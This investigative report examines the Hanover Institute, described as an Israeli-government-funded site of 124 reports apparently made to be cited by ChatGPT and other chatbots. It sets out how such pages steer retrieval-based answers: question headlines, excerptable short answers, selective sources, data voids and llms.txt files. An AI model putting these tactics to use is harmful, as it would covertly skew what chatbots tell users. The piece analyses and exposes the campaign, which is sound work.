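# Did the Hanover Institute campaign change what ChatGPT says about Gaza?

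## What the Hanover Institute was and who paid for it

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that presents itself as an American research institute studying antisemitism. Between 6 and 14 August 2026 it published 124 unsigned reports on Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism, with titles such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?". The Israeli government funded it through a German advertising company and a New York media firm. Nearly every title reads like something a person would type into a chatbot, and the journalists who investigated the site concluded that its makers wanted ChatGPT and similar systems to repeat what was in the reports.

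There is good evidence that ChatGPT found the Hanover reports, but very little on whether they changed what it tells people about Gaza. Reporters saw chatbots cite the site. ChatGPT cited Hanover when Politico, which broke the story, asked it neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, and other newspapers ran their own checks. These were all spot checks, made after the reports had gone online. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions before and after 6 August, or with and without the Hanover reports among its sources.

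### The chain of contracts

The Israel Government Advertising Agency (LaPam) worked through Havas Media Germany, a Frankfurt company in the Havas advertising group. Havas Media Germany hired Piro Inc., a media company in New York. Piro described this arrangement in *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), a U.S. Department of Justice form it filed on 2 June.

On that form, Piro named two Israeli officials as its contacts, Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), the fullest investigation of the site, draws on Israeli press reports to identify Shayovitch as an outside adviser brought in by the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. Shayovitch shares control of the public diplomacy budget with the ministry's director general. LaPam is named on the contract, but the Foreign Ministry appears to be the real customer.

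Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper each own half of Piro. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* credits Rosenberg as the producer of Spike Lee's *Inside Man*. Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization, its version of generative engine optimisation, which means writing and formatting pages so that chatbots are more likely to find and cite them. Its agreement for the Israeli account contains nothing about chatbots. The claim that the reports were meant for chatbots is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, based on the reports' titles, what Piro sells, and the involvement of a start-up called Res.

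Res sells software that helps businesses get cited by ChatGPT and its competitors. Politico reported that Res built and operated the Hanover site, according to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza*. Two other facts support this. On 13 August the Guardian archived a file from the Hanover site that was meant to tell AI systems what the site contained, but it was Res's standard file, which described Res and did not mention Hanover. Res's founder, Hai Tran, had also registered with the Justice Department on 22 July as a subcontractor to Piro, with the title of digital strategist and a flat fee of $50,000. The Jerusalem Post, which reviewed the filings separately, correctly cautions that they do not show Tran working on Hanover in particular, but the file makes it hard to believe that Res had no part in the site.

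The public record of the money goes back only as far as Havas. Its American subsidiary had to itemise what it received while it was a registered agent on the Israeli account. The subsidiary ended that registration on 31 October 2025, a week after the German company made the first of its recorded payments to another American contractor. The German company doesn't have to file anything, because American law treats it as the foreign client, not the agent. In Israel, the Guardian found a $58.3 million LaPam contract with Havas that expired in March 2024, but found no later award covering the months in which Havas paid $24.9 million to American firms. Those payments went to two other contractors, one of which was the company of Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Piro was a minor supplier by comparison.

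### Disclosure under FARA

Most of what is known about the arrangement comes from disclosures required by the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda. Barry (2026) writes in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* that the law aims to let the government and the public identify foreign influence on American policy and opinion. The Act requires disclosure but does not ban propaganda. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people must register if they do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign principal, a term that covers foreign governments and those acting for them. Agents must file their contracts, report payments, and submit copies of the materials they distribute, which must carry a conspicuous disclosure statement.

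Piro did register, also on 2 June. In its *Registration Statement* (2026), the firm said it expected to reach the "General Public" in English through websites, social media and short videos, with the addresses still "to be determined", and declared that the work would include political activities. It began filing Hanover reports with the Justice Department on 7 August. Every page of the site has a notice at the foot stating that Piro distributes the material on behalf of Havas and the Israeli government's advertising agency.

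Hanover was an odd sort of front, because a notice at the bottom of its reports identified the government behind it. But the Guardian could find no legal entity of that name in any jurisdiction, no street address and no named staff. The site's terms of use place it under the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established", without naming the state. Someone who reads only a chatbot's summary of a Hanover report won't see what the notice discloses unless the chatbot includes it.

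### What the contracts were worth

Press accounts put the cost at $100,000, $900,000 or $1 million. These figures are consistent when the documents are read in order, and the Jerusalem Post has the clearest account of them.

The $900,000 comes from a paper dated 30 April 2026. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* calls it an invoice, but it is a work order, an agreed list of services with prices, and its title is "Digital Storytelling Pilot". Most of it concerns video:

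| Item in the April work order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Strategy, scripts and content development | $190,000 |
| Oversight of video production | $80,000 |
| Video production (crews, performers, locations, editing) | $400,000 |
| Distribution advice and evaluation | $95,000 |
| Media strategy consultation | $35,000 |
| Measurement and analytics | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$900,000** |

Nothing in the order refers to a research institute or written reports. Its measurement line includes fees for an independent firm to track the campaign's performance. Neither Piro nor Havas has made any results from that firm public, and any results would probably concern the videos.

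The $100,000 comes from a further work order, the "Fact-Based Content Initiative", which was to run for two months at $50,000 a month. Under it, Piro took on research, editorial work and distribution for a public information project of Israel's Foreign Ministry. This is evidently the $100,000 campaign that Politico reported, not a third sum. 404 Media dates the work order to 20 June and the Jerusalem Post to 20 July. The July date fits the other filings better, because Tran registered two days after it and Piro notified the Justice Department of an additional work order on 29 July.

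The two orders have a combined contract value of $1 million, which is not necessarily the amount paid or the amount spent on Hanover. The filings don't support Responsible Statecraft's statement that Piro "has received" $900,000. Piro reported on 2 June that it had received nothing, and the work orders don't show what Havas paid afterwards. Only the July order's description resembles the Hanover site. If all of that order's money went into the site, the reports cost about $800 each. The figure could be higher, because some of the April money may have gone into the site as well.

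### Nine days in August

Most later coverage is based on the Guardian's count. The newspaper found 124 reports dated from 6 to 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words, or about 4,500 words per report. Of these, 73, with almost 354,000 words, came on 12 and 13 August.

Some of the reports also carry earlier dates. The Hanover Institute's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) is dated 25 June and its *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) is dated 7 July. Both are marked as updated on 6 August, and Piro filed copies of them on 7 August. The institute may have prepared reports before it opened the site, or it may have backdated them to look more established. If the dates are genuine, work on the reports began before the July order existed, which would be a reason to think the April money paid for some of that work.

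Politico's story appeared on 14 August. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists it under the title "Israeli PR wants to answer your ChatGPT questions" and dates the incident to the same day. The institute then stopped publishing, and by 26 August the Guardian had found no new report since the first coverage.

It is less clear what happened after that. The U.S. Department of Justice's register of filings lists one more person registered to work under Piro on 19 August and 21 more sets of informational materials from Piro between 23 August and 4 September, so the contract was still active. The filings do not prove that the site had started up again. Piro's numbering had reached only 38 on 14 August, when 124 reports were already online, so the later filings could be from a backlog. They could also contain videos from the April project.

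The site stayed online after it was exposed. In late August, Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* described it as still online, with its affiliations on the "About" page. *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) still linked to it on 6 October. The link is weak evidence that the site still loaded then, but there has been no report of anyone taking it down.

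### What Piro and the institute say

Rosenberg told Politico that the Israeli government hired Piro to put "accurate, sourced facts" on the public record and to counter misinformation about Israel. The Foreign Ministry has denied that Israel conducts "influence operations" in the United States and says it takes care to follow American law. The available record mostly supports the claim about following the law, since Piro registered two months before the first reports appeared.

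The institute says on its website that it does not name its researchers because a finding should rest on its sources and because the subject attracts harassment. It says that Piro, whose name is on every page and in the Justice Department's register, is accountable. It also attributes the project to an unnamed founder who, at the age of ten, asked a relative by marriage about the number tattooed on the man's arm and learned that he had survived Auschwitz. The filings do not identify the founder.

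The institute at first said on its site that it operated without external funding. After 14 August it added a funding page saying this "was true when it was written". That is possible if the sentence was written very early, since Piro had received nothing by 2 June. But both work orders were in place before 6 August, so the statement was at best out of date by the time any reports were available. The institute now calls itself government-funded and no longer claims to be "independent, nonpartisan or neutral".

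The institute still maintains that its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions before publication, according to AIthropology Lab's *לייצר את המקור כדי לייצר את התשובה* (2026), a commentary in Hebrew. Some evidence supports this. Responsible Statecraft found a Hanover report that treats foreign funding of universities as a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, though Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. The contracts are evidence against the claim. Under the July order, Piro was to produce content about Israel and about other subjects that the client and the ministry identified, and the April order includes managing a process of "content review and approval". Neither document is explicitly about Hanover, so they do not refute the claim, but a funder that picks subjects in the contract has less need to pick them later. Separately, AIthropology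 Lab points out that the funding page lets readers trace the money, but they cannot find out who wrote a report or who checked it.

### How a web page gets into an answer

A chatbot can draw on a page like Hanover's in two ways. The first is through training. A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns from a very large body of text, called training data, that the developer collects before release. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts this text better. The model retains mostly patterns, along with some passages nearly word for word, but no record of where each came from. A page that goes online after the collection has ended cannot be in the training data. The second way is web retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web while answering, reads some of the pages it finds, and uses their text to write its reply. A page can influence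 replies this way within days of publication, and the reply usually includes a visible citation. Retrieval does not alter the model, so the page has no further influence once the search stops returning it.

Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, who reported on Hanover early, told the Guardian he finds the training route more worrying, because a chatbot that repeats what it learned in training gives the user no source to check. The citations reporters saw in August must have come through retrieval, because Politico's story ran eight days after the first reports went up, far too soon for a new model to have been trained on them and released.

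## How the reports were written for chatbots

The format of the Hanover reports suits both steps of retrieval, finding pages and using their text in a reply. The institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) is a convenient example because it addresses one of the main accusations against Israel and has the site's usual layout.

### One report, part by part

The Guardian found that all but one of the 124 headlines open with a question. The exception is probably a report on American universities whose headline puts the question after a colon. Some of the questions don't sound like anything a user would ask, such as "Does Hamas Account for Deaths Caused by Hamas Itself?", an example given in Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026). The pages' web addresses look like working titles and are blunter than the headlines. The address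 of "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" contains the words "starvation policy claim and the standard", and the address of a report on who the aggressor is contains "aggressor framing and the definitions". Whoever named these pages seems to have started with an accusation to answer and added the question later.

The title of the war crimes report is a question, and the paragraph below it gives the answer, beginning "No court has entered a verdict on war crimes in Gaza". The report then lists its key findings, followed by eight sections that each have a question as a heading and a direct answer in the opening lines. A methodology note, a conclusion and eight "frequently asked questions" follow, for a total of seventeen questions on one page, including the title. Chatbot search tools often compare a user's question with short passages instead of whole pages, so each question and answer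 gives the page another chance to match. A chatbot could find the same Hanover page for a user who asks how an arrest warrant differs from a conviction and for one who asks whether Hamas committed war crimes. The short answers also make sense on their own, so a model can easily reuse them.

The reports' tone is flat and careful. Nearly every number comes with its source and a warning about its limits. The institute also gives the accusations a good deal of space, listing war crimes findings by a UN commission of inquiry, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, and mentioning the commission's genocide finding of September 2025.

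The reference list is less balanced than the text. Its thirteen entries have no links, like the references that 404 Media saw elsewhere on the site. Five are publications of the Israeli government or military. Three more come from the American Jewish Committee, the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs and NGO Monitor, which usually take Israel's side. Another three are academic studies of attitudes to Jews. The last two are a brief from the Palestinian statistics bureau and the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. The list includes nothing by the UN commission, Human Rights Watch or Amnesty, although the institute describes their findings at length. It also omits the court's decision on the arrest warrants. Readers get several references for checking Israel's aid figures but none for checking the accusations against Israel.

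Like many Hanover reports, this one discusses antisemitism, in the last section before the methodology note. The section's main evidence is a 2022 study by Becker, Ascone and Troschke of comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German news outlets. The researchers collected the comments in May 2021, more than two years before the war in Gaza began. The Guardian counted 454 citations of the study in 88 of the 124 reports, an average of about five each. Those 88 reports include some on land registration and the expulsions of 1948. Wullman (2026), writing for the Israeli news site Ynet in *124 reports in nine days*, gives the same figures, which he took from the Guardian.

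The study can't support much of what the institute uses it to claim. Becker and colleagues classed 26.9% of 1,504 British comments as antisemitic, or about 405, and found an analogy with apartheid in 5.2% of those, or about 21 Facebook comments. Their coding scheme was based on the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, whose examples include comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis, so some of the overlap between harsh criticism of Israel and antisemitism follows from the definition. The institute concedes that none of its studies measures whether a legal accusation is accurate, but it still closes by asking how much of the talk of war crimes is the charge itself and how much is "the freight it picks up on the way". Cleveland-Stout summarised the reports' usual ending for the Guardian as "just talking about this though could contribute to antisemitism".

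### How true statements can tilt an answer

The war crimes report is slanted even where its statements are true. For example, it says that no court has ruled, a point the Guardian found in 20 of the 124 reports. This is true of war crimes in Gaza, but it is very weak evidence about what happened there. The International Criminal Court does not hold trials without the accused, and nobody has arrested Benjamin Netanyahu or his former defence minister Yoav Gallant, so there would be no verdict whether they were guilty or innocent. One section heading is "Has any court convicted Israel of war crimes in Gaza?", but the International Criminal Court could never convict Israel because it tries individuals, not states. The institute does explain the rule about trials several paragraphs down, but a chatbot that summarises the page in three sentences could easily keep the opening line and leave out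 the explanation.

The Guardian found the phrase "a party to the events" in 55 reports, attached to both Israeli and Palestinian figures. It also appears in the subtitle of the Hanover Institute's *What Does the Documentary Record Show About Civilian Harm in Gaza?* (2026). The caveat is fair, but applying it to every count hides differences in how well the counts were made and whether others checked them. The Guardian complained that this leaves readers thinking that little about Gaza can be established.

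The evidence can also be uneven when the caveats are equal. The war crimes report has a section on the accusation that Israel used starvation as a method of warfare, with a table of five Israeli figures. Four are about aid, including 1,778,363 metric tons of food between October 2025 and June 2026. The fifth, oddly, is the Israeli military's count of people it describes as terrorists killed in Gaza. The institute acknowledges that the food figure is weak because it relies on what suppliers declared, not on weighing at the crossings. The section gives no figures for malnutrition or deaths from hunger, so a chatbot that used it to answer a question about starvation would find exact numbers for food going in but nothing to compare them with.

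The institute can also truthfully say that evidence is missing, because it chose which evidence to look at. The Hanover Institute's *Have Israeli Heavy Bombs Wiped Out Entire Families and Neighborhoods?* (2026) begins with "Yes" and cites a Reuters report of one air strike that killed 35 members of the Hamdan family. It then says that no record "carried here" describes a neighbourhood where "every building and every resident was eliminated", a far stricter test than most people would have in mind when they ask the question. Its counts of families that lost ten or more relatives stop in November 2023, though the report is dated August 2026, and it explains that later totals "do not appear in the sources carried here". The words "carried here" limit both statements to the sources the institute chose, but a summary would probably drop them and imply that the evidence does not exist.

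The starvation report uses a cruder version of the same technique. In passages quoted by 404 Media, it grants that a reader who has seen the claim presented as a consensus "has encountered something real", then argues that "Six documents from five bodies is a count of assertions". By this reasoning, another organisation reaching the same conclusion adds nothing, because it too gathered material, applied its own threshold and published. The institute's argument has some merit if the organisations all relied on the same sources, but it gives no weight to the possibility that they gathered evidence separately, in which case their agreement would be substantial support for the claim.

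An answer based on such pages might contain no errors but still mention the lack of a verdict before the UN commission's findings, or present hunger in Gaza as a dispute over tonnage. A fact-checker looking for false claims would miss this effect. It could be found only by comparing the answer with the one ChatGPT would have given without those pages.

### Reports that contradict Israeli claims

Some of the reports are awkward for the Israeli government. The clearest case is the Hanover Institute's *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026), which goes against Netanyahu's explanation of campus antisemitism. The institute compared 20 campuses and found a correlation of only 0.40 between foreign funding and recorded antisemitic incidents. Cornell disclosed the most foreign money, $4.2 billion, and had a middling number of incidents.

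Instead of foreign money, the institute points to arrests at the pro-Palestinian protests of spring 2024, which correlate with the incidents at 0.81. It repeats that this does not show that protests cause antisemitism, and it admits that famous campuses attract more protest and more monitoring. It also notes that the incidents run from 2015 to 2026 while the arrests come from one season, and that Columbia, with 493 incidents, is an extreme outlier. With only 20 campuses, one outlier can account for much of a correlation. So the report drops one Israeli talking point, but a chatbot that quoted its headline finding would link antisemitism to the protest movement rather than to foreign money.

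Responsible Statecraft found a milder example in a report on whether the Israeli military is the world's most moral army. The report cites a 2022 poll in which only 47% of Israeli Jews agreed that it is. Other reports lean pro-Israel. One casts doubt on UNICEF's figure for damage to infrastructure in Gaza, and another found contested claims in 19 of the 36 most-watched explainer videos on Israel and Gaza, most of them favourable to the Palestinian account.

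The concessions may be deliberate, since a site that never disagreed with its funder would be less believable. They could equally have appeared because someone generated many reports quickly from mixed sources and nobody checked each one against the government's line. The evidence made public so far doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Who or what wrote them

AI very likely wrote most of the text. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 randomly chosen articles through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. It flagged all of them, 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. 404 Media tested three articles with another program, Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.

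Neither program can prove authorship. Both look for statistical patterns in wording, and they are more likely to mistake dry, formulaic prose for AI writing. The "human" results for the bibliographies are weak evidence too, because a list of authors and titles looks much the same whether a person or an AI compiles it. Still, if Responsible Statecraft's sample was random and GPTZero was right about all 12, we can be 95% confident that AI wrote about three-quarters or more of the site. The pace of publication also suggests heavy use of AI, although the institute may have prepared some reports in advance.

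In the starvation report, the passage that 404 Media called word salad includes the sentence "The reframe is the denominator." That reads like a leftover from a set of writing instructions in which "the reframe" was the step where the writer changes the terms of an accusation. If so, a person wrote the instructions or at least approved them. The detectors can't show who picked the topics and sources, or how much anyone edited the drafts.

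### What Piro and Res sell

Generative engine optimisation grew out of search engine optimisation, the practice of getting web pages to the top of Google's results. Porath describes the newer practice as adapting the idea for people who read only a chatbot's answer. Res's software analyses how chatbots find and present sources, and shows customers how to write pages that chatbots are likely to treat as credible.

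Piro tells potential clients that measuring their visibility is not enough. Its sales page, *Does AI tell the right story about your brand?*, describes a loop in which the company maps what models read about a client on sites such as Reddit and YouTube, tracks how often chatbots cite the client and its competitors, and writes "structured, verifiable" content to fill the gaps. The Guardian also found a statement on Piro's website that the finished work can appear "on your site or on trusted third-party properties we build". The Hanover site fits that description well, with the Israeli government in place of the brand. Neither this sales material nor Daniel Rosenberg's LinkedIn posts about it contain test results.

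404 Media took the site's llms.txt file as a sign that the makers wrote the reports for language models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed this kind of file in 2024. It describes a website and lists its main contents in plain text, so that a model can read them without processing menus and page design. The file can affect a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot retrieves and uses it.

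In Hanover's case the file is weaker evidence than it looks, because as late as 13 August it was still Res's standard file and may have come with the platform. The site's operators later replaced it with a version written for Hanover, which is better evidence of intent. They also removed Res's name from the site. The file is unlikely to have helped get Hanover cited, because ChatGPT was citing the site by 14 August, and a day earlier the file contained nothing about it that a chatbot could have used.

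There are more general reasons for doubt. John Mueller of Google said in April 2025 that no AI service he knew of had announced using llms.txt files, and that website owners could see from their server logs that the services did not request them. Later that year SE Ranking, which sells search software, compared about 300,000 web domains and found no clear relation between having the file and being cited by chatbots. AI companies may have changed their practice since.

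### Whether the format works

Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that language models are more likely to use text with concrete statistics and strong citations, and that the Hanover articles have both. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that people working for Brad Parscale on another Israeli contract built an imitation AI platform, tested whether it drew on their websites, and found that it most readily picked up text based on solid sources. Parscale's team had a service to sell, and its finding applies to ChatGPT only if the imitation platform behaves like ChatGPT.

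The idea has some experimental support. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) tested it in *GEO*, the paper that named generative engine optimisation. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answer 10,000 queries from the top five Google results. They then rewrote pages in nine ways and measured how much of the answer drew on each page, giving more weight to sentences near the start of the answer. Adding quotations, statistics or citations raised a page's share by roughly 30 to 40%. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old search engine trick, did not help. Pages low in the search results gained most from added citations, which would help a new website with no reputation.

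But these pages were already among the five given to the model, so the experiment could not show whether statistics and citations help a page get found. A page can also supply more of an answer's words without changing the answer's conclusion.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied persuasion more directly in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected disputed yes-or-no questions and real web pages arguing each side, showed models one page from each side, and recorded which page the answer agreed with. Relevance to the question mattered most. Models agreed with a page more often after it was edited to relate more closely to the question, while adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made little difference. This is close to the opposite of Lee's view, but both findings can be true, because references might get a page more space in an answer without making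 the model more likely to agree with it.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) later tested methods of rewriting pages for chatbots across several kinds of task and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list of sources that the model received worked much better, and that is what ordinary search optimisation tries to do. The benefits of rewriting also shrank as more competing pages used the same methods.

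Based on these experiments, the question headlines and the short answers under them probably helped Hanover more than the tables, the references or the neutral voice did. That is a guess, because the experiments used other pages and models older than the ones behind ChatGPT in August 2026. The pages that Wan and colleagues used also argued for yes or for no, so an answer could visibly side with one of them, whereas Hanover's report on war crimes never quite argues for either. If the report influences a model's answer at all, it would be by leading the model to start with the absence of a verdict, and none of these experiments measured whether models pick up that kind of emphasis.

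## Did ChatGPT find and cite the reports?

Politico saw ChatGPT find and cite Hanover reports within about a week of the first August publications. Both Politico and the Jerusalem Post saw Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, do the same, but Novara Media tried similar questions and got no Hanover citations. The published tests are too small to show how often ordinary users saw such citations.

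### From question to citation

NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) summarises the documentation in which OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity describe how their chatbots search the web. The process is much the same for all four, and a new website can be excluded at any stage.

ChatGPT does not search for every question, and when it answers from training alone, it cannot find or cite a Hanover report. Questions about recent events usually prompt a search, and a user can also ask for one. A question about whether Israel's army is moral may or may not prompt a search. When the Jerusalem Post asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, that question, Grok used no sources, so it could not have cited Hanover.

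When ChatGPT searches, it can turn the user's question into one or more queries, look at the results and search again before it answers. A Hanover headline therefore has to match a query the user never sees. "Is Israel starving people in Gaza?" might become "Gaza starvation policy evidence", which is closer to the web address of Hanover's starvation report than to its headline. A page with a question in its title and keywords in its address can match either wording. The rewriting can also keep Hanover out of the results, for instance if ChatGPT adds "UN" to the query and gets mostly UN documents.

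The queries go to a search provider, which returns a ranked list of pages from its index, the store of pages it has already collected. Programs called crawlers collect these pages, and a page that no crawler has visited can't appear in the results. OpenAI uses one crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search and another, GPTBot, for material that may go into training. A site's owner can allow either one and block the other. Hanover's makers had good reason to allow the search crawler.

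Ranking is harder for a new site because search engines usually favour pages that established websites link to, and in early August hardly anyone could have linked to Hanover. But NoonPost mentions a Hanover page dated 26 June. If that page was online then, crawlers had seven weeks, rather than eight days, to find the site before Politico's story. The news coverage may have helped the site's ranking afterwards, because some of the articles link to it. Novara Media's article links directly to four of the reports.

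ChatGPT then passes text from some of the results to the model, often as excerpts. The short answers under Hanover's headings are easy to excerpt. But an excerpt from the key findings at the top of a page would leave out the funding notice at the bottom, so the text the model receives might not show who paid for the report.

Finally, the model writes the answer and the chatbot attaches links. The model can ignore a page it received, or use it for only one sentence in twenty. The links are also an imperfect record of what it used. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT's, and found made-up links and citations to copies of articles instead of the originals. Those tools date from early 2025, and today's are probably better.

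A chatbot could still, in principle, take Hanover's text from a US government website, because Piro files the reports with the Justice Department, which puts them online. A copy of the Hanover homepage was also on Res's website until Politico asked the company about it, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. None of the testers mentions a citation to a copy, but any who counted only citations to Hanover's own address would have missed one.

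### What the reporters saw

Four news organisations tested chatbots for Hanover citations in August:

| Tester | Date of publication | What the reporters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 14 August | Neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover |
| The Jerusalem Post | Between 14 and 21 August | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover; Claude and Gemini did not cite it; Grok used no sources |
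| Novara Media | 21 August | "Similar questions" | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use Hanover |
| The Guardian | 26 August | A request for new research by the Hanover Institute | ChatGPT linked to four reports and warned of controversy about the institute |

The Jerusalem Post, Novara Media and the Guardian did not publish the number of attempts, the exact dates, the model versions or the search settings. The Guardian says only that it used ChatGPT's web version. The accounts of Politico's test by Calcalist, Politis and NoonPost omit these details and the wording of the questions. Search must have been on, since the reports were too new to be in the training data.

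Politico's test is the most important evidence about ChatGPT because it is the only test in which ChatGPT cited Hanover without the user naming the institute. Calcalist reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site's articles. NoonPost says they did so "repeatedly" but gives no number.

There is less evidence here than a quick search suggests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026) records both chatbots citing Hanover "in neutral queries", but it relies on the Politico and Guardian articles and adds no test of its own. Novara Media says that Piro ran the tests behind Politico's results. That would make the results much less convincing, since Piro sells the service they would advertise. But this is probably a mistake, because every other account says that Politico ran the tests.

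The Jerusalem Post reports no ChatGPT test of its own. It says that Claude did not "independently" cite Hanover, which might mean that Claude cited it after the reporter brought up the site, though the word "independently" might not mean anything in particular.

Politico and Novara Media got opposite results from the same two chatbots, at most a week apart if Politico tested shortly before it published. Different questions could explain this. So could chance, since a chatbot may run different searches when asked the same thing twice. Location could also matter. Ynetnews' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* describes a study by Whitebox, an Israeli firm that monitors what chatbots say about brands and countries. Whitebox submitted identical prompts about Israel from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain, and found that ChatGPT framed its answers differently in each country, partly because it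 drew on local sources. Politico is American and Novara Media is British, so ChatGPT may have given them different search results.

### Why the wording of the question matters

A data void is a question on which few reliable pages exist, so a new page is easy to find. The term comes from Microsoft researchers, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) applies it to chatbots. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which tested the leading chatbots on both well-covered and obscure events. Asked about the massacre at Bucha in Ukraine, all of them except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. They did worse on a Russian state media story that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike in January 2025. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Reliable outlets had no reason to write about a man who didn't exist, so the chatbots had few other pages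 to draw on, and several repeated the invented story as fact.

A search for what is happening in Gaza brings up news agencies, UN bodies, aid organisations and court documents, many of them on sites with years of links behind them. A new website is unlikely to outrank them. But search engines rank pages separately for each query, and Hanover's makers chose some very specific questions. There must be thousands of pages about casualty counts in Gaza, but probably very few with a headline like "Does Hamas Account for Deaths Caused by Hamas Itself?" Someone who searched for that sentence could well find Hanover near the top of the results.

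The Jerusalem Post's question was almost exactly the title of a Hanover report, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" Perplexity's heavy use of the site is therefore weak evidence about what it would cite if a user asked how Israeli soldiers behave in Gaza. Israeli leaders have called the IDF the world's most moral army for years, and critics have disputed it for as long, so the subject was hardly a data void. The close match with the title may have been enough to make Perplexity use the site.

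A close match doesn't guarantee a citation either. Claude and Gemini left Hanover out of their answers to the same question. Axios found in April that ChatGPT cited none of Brad Parscale's pro-Israel websites, even when the search used language from one of them.

Politico's neutral questions may not be a better test, because a neutral question can still be very close to a Hanover title. "Is anti-Zionism antisemitism?", for example, is the exact title of a Hanover report. If Politico used questions like that, it showed only that ChatGPT could find a page when given its title. If it asked something broader, such as what has happened to civilians in Gaza, then ChatGPT cited Hanover despite far stronger competing sources, and many more users were likely to come across the reports.

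A tester could easily find out which is closer to the truth by asking ChatGPT about the same subject in Hanover's exact words, in a paraphrase, and as a broad question, many times each. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

After 14 August, a search for the title of a Hanover report could also bring up a news article explaining that Israel paid for the report, because journalists who covered the site quoted its titles in full. That might be why Novara Media found no Hanover citations when Politico had, although the wording of Novara's questions or luck would explain it just as well.

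### What the citations were for

The Guardian's test shows the effect of that coverage. ChatGPT linked to four Hanover reports, but its answer included a warning that the institute was the subject of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists". The answer also summarised and linked to reporting by the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft. Unlike the citations Politico found, these links came after the user had asked about Hanover by name, and the answer gave good reason to distrust the institute.

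Anyone counting Hanover's appearances in ChatGPT's answers would have to separate answers that rely on the site for a claim about Israel from answers that discuss who paid for the site. Otherwise, press coverage exposing the campaign would raise the count and make the campaign look more successful.

A chatbot could also cite Hanover for a claim about Israel that doesn't favour Israel. For example, it could cite the report on the "most moral army" only for its poll, in which fewer than half of Israeli Jews agreed with that description. The accounts of Politico's test don't quote the sentences in which ChatGPT linked to Hanover, so from them we can't tell whether the links supported disputed claims or routine facts. They also don't say whether ChatGPT mentioned the Israeli government. The Jerusalem Post says only that Perplexity's answer relied heavily on the site. Whether any of these citations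 changed the chatbots' conclusions is a separate question.

Nick Cleveland-Stout asked Perplexity's chatbot about the disclosure at the foot of Hanover's pages. He told the Guardian that the reply left users to open the site and decide whether to trust it, and he questioned how many would. His objection is fair, since many people use a chatbot to avoid opening the sources. But the reply is weak evidence of the company's policy, because a chatbot generates each answer anew and may answer differently the next time.

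### What the AI companies did

The main press accounts include no statement from OpenAI or Perplexity about Hanover. The journalists may not have asked for one. The Guardian lists Piro, Havas, LaPam, Res and the institute among those it contacted, and the Jerusalem Post lists the same organisations except Res. Neither mentions contacting an AI company. The companies may have responded elsewhere or acted without announcing it.

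The Guardian's test shows that OpenAI had not removed Hanover from ChatGPT's search completely, because ChatGPT was still linking to the reports in late August. OpenAI could still have lowered the site's ranking for general questions without affecting a search for it by name. The warning is not good evidence that OpenAI had intervened, because ChatGPT had found the Quincy Institute's articles and could have taken the warning from them.

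OpenAI does act against influence campaigns whose operators use its products. In late August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned a group of Russian ChatGPT users who ran a campaign promoting the "Burke Institute". According to OpenAI, posts from individual accounts got few views, though some of the campaign's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI could ban these people because they used ChatGPT. Hanover appeared in ChatGPT's answers as an outside website, so banning accounts would not address it. OpenAI would have to exclude the site from search, rank it lower or label it.

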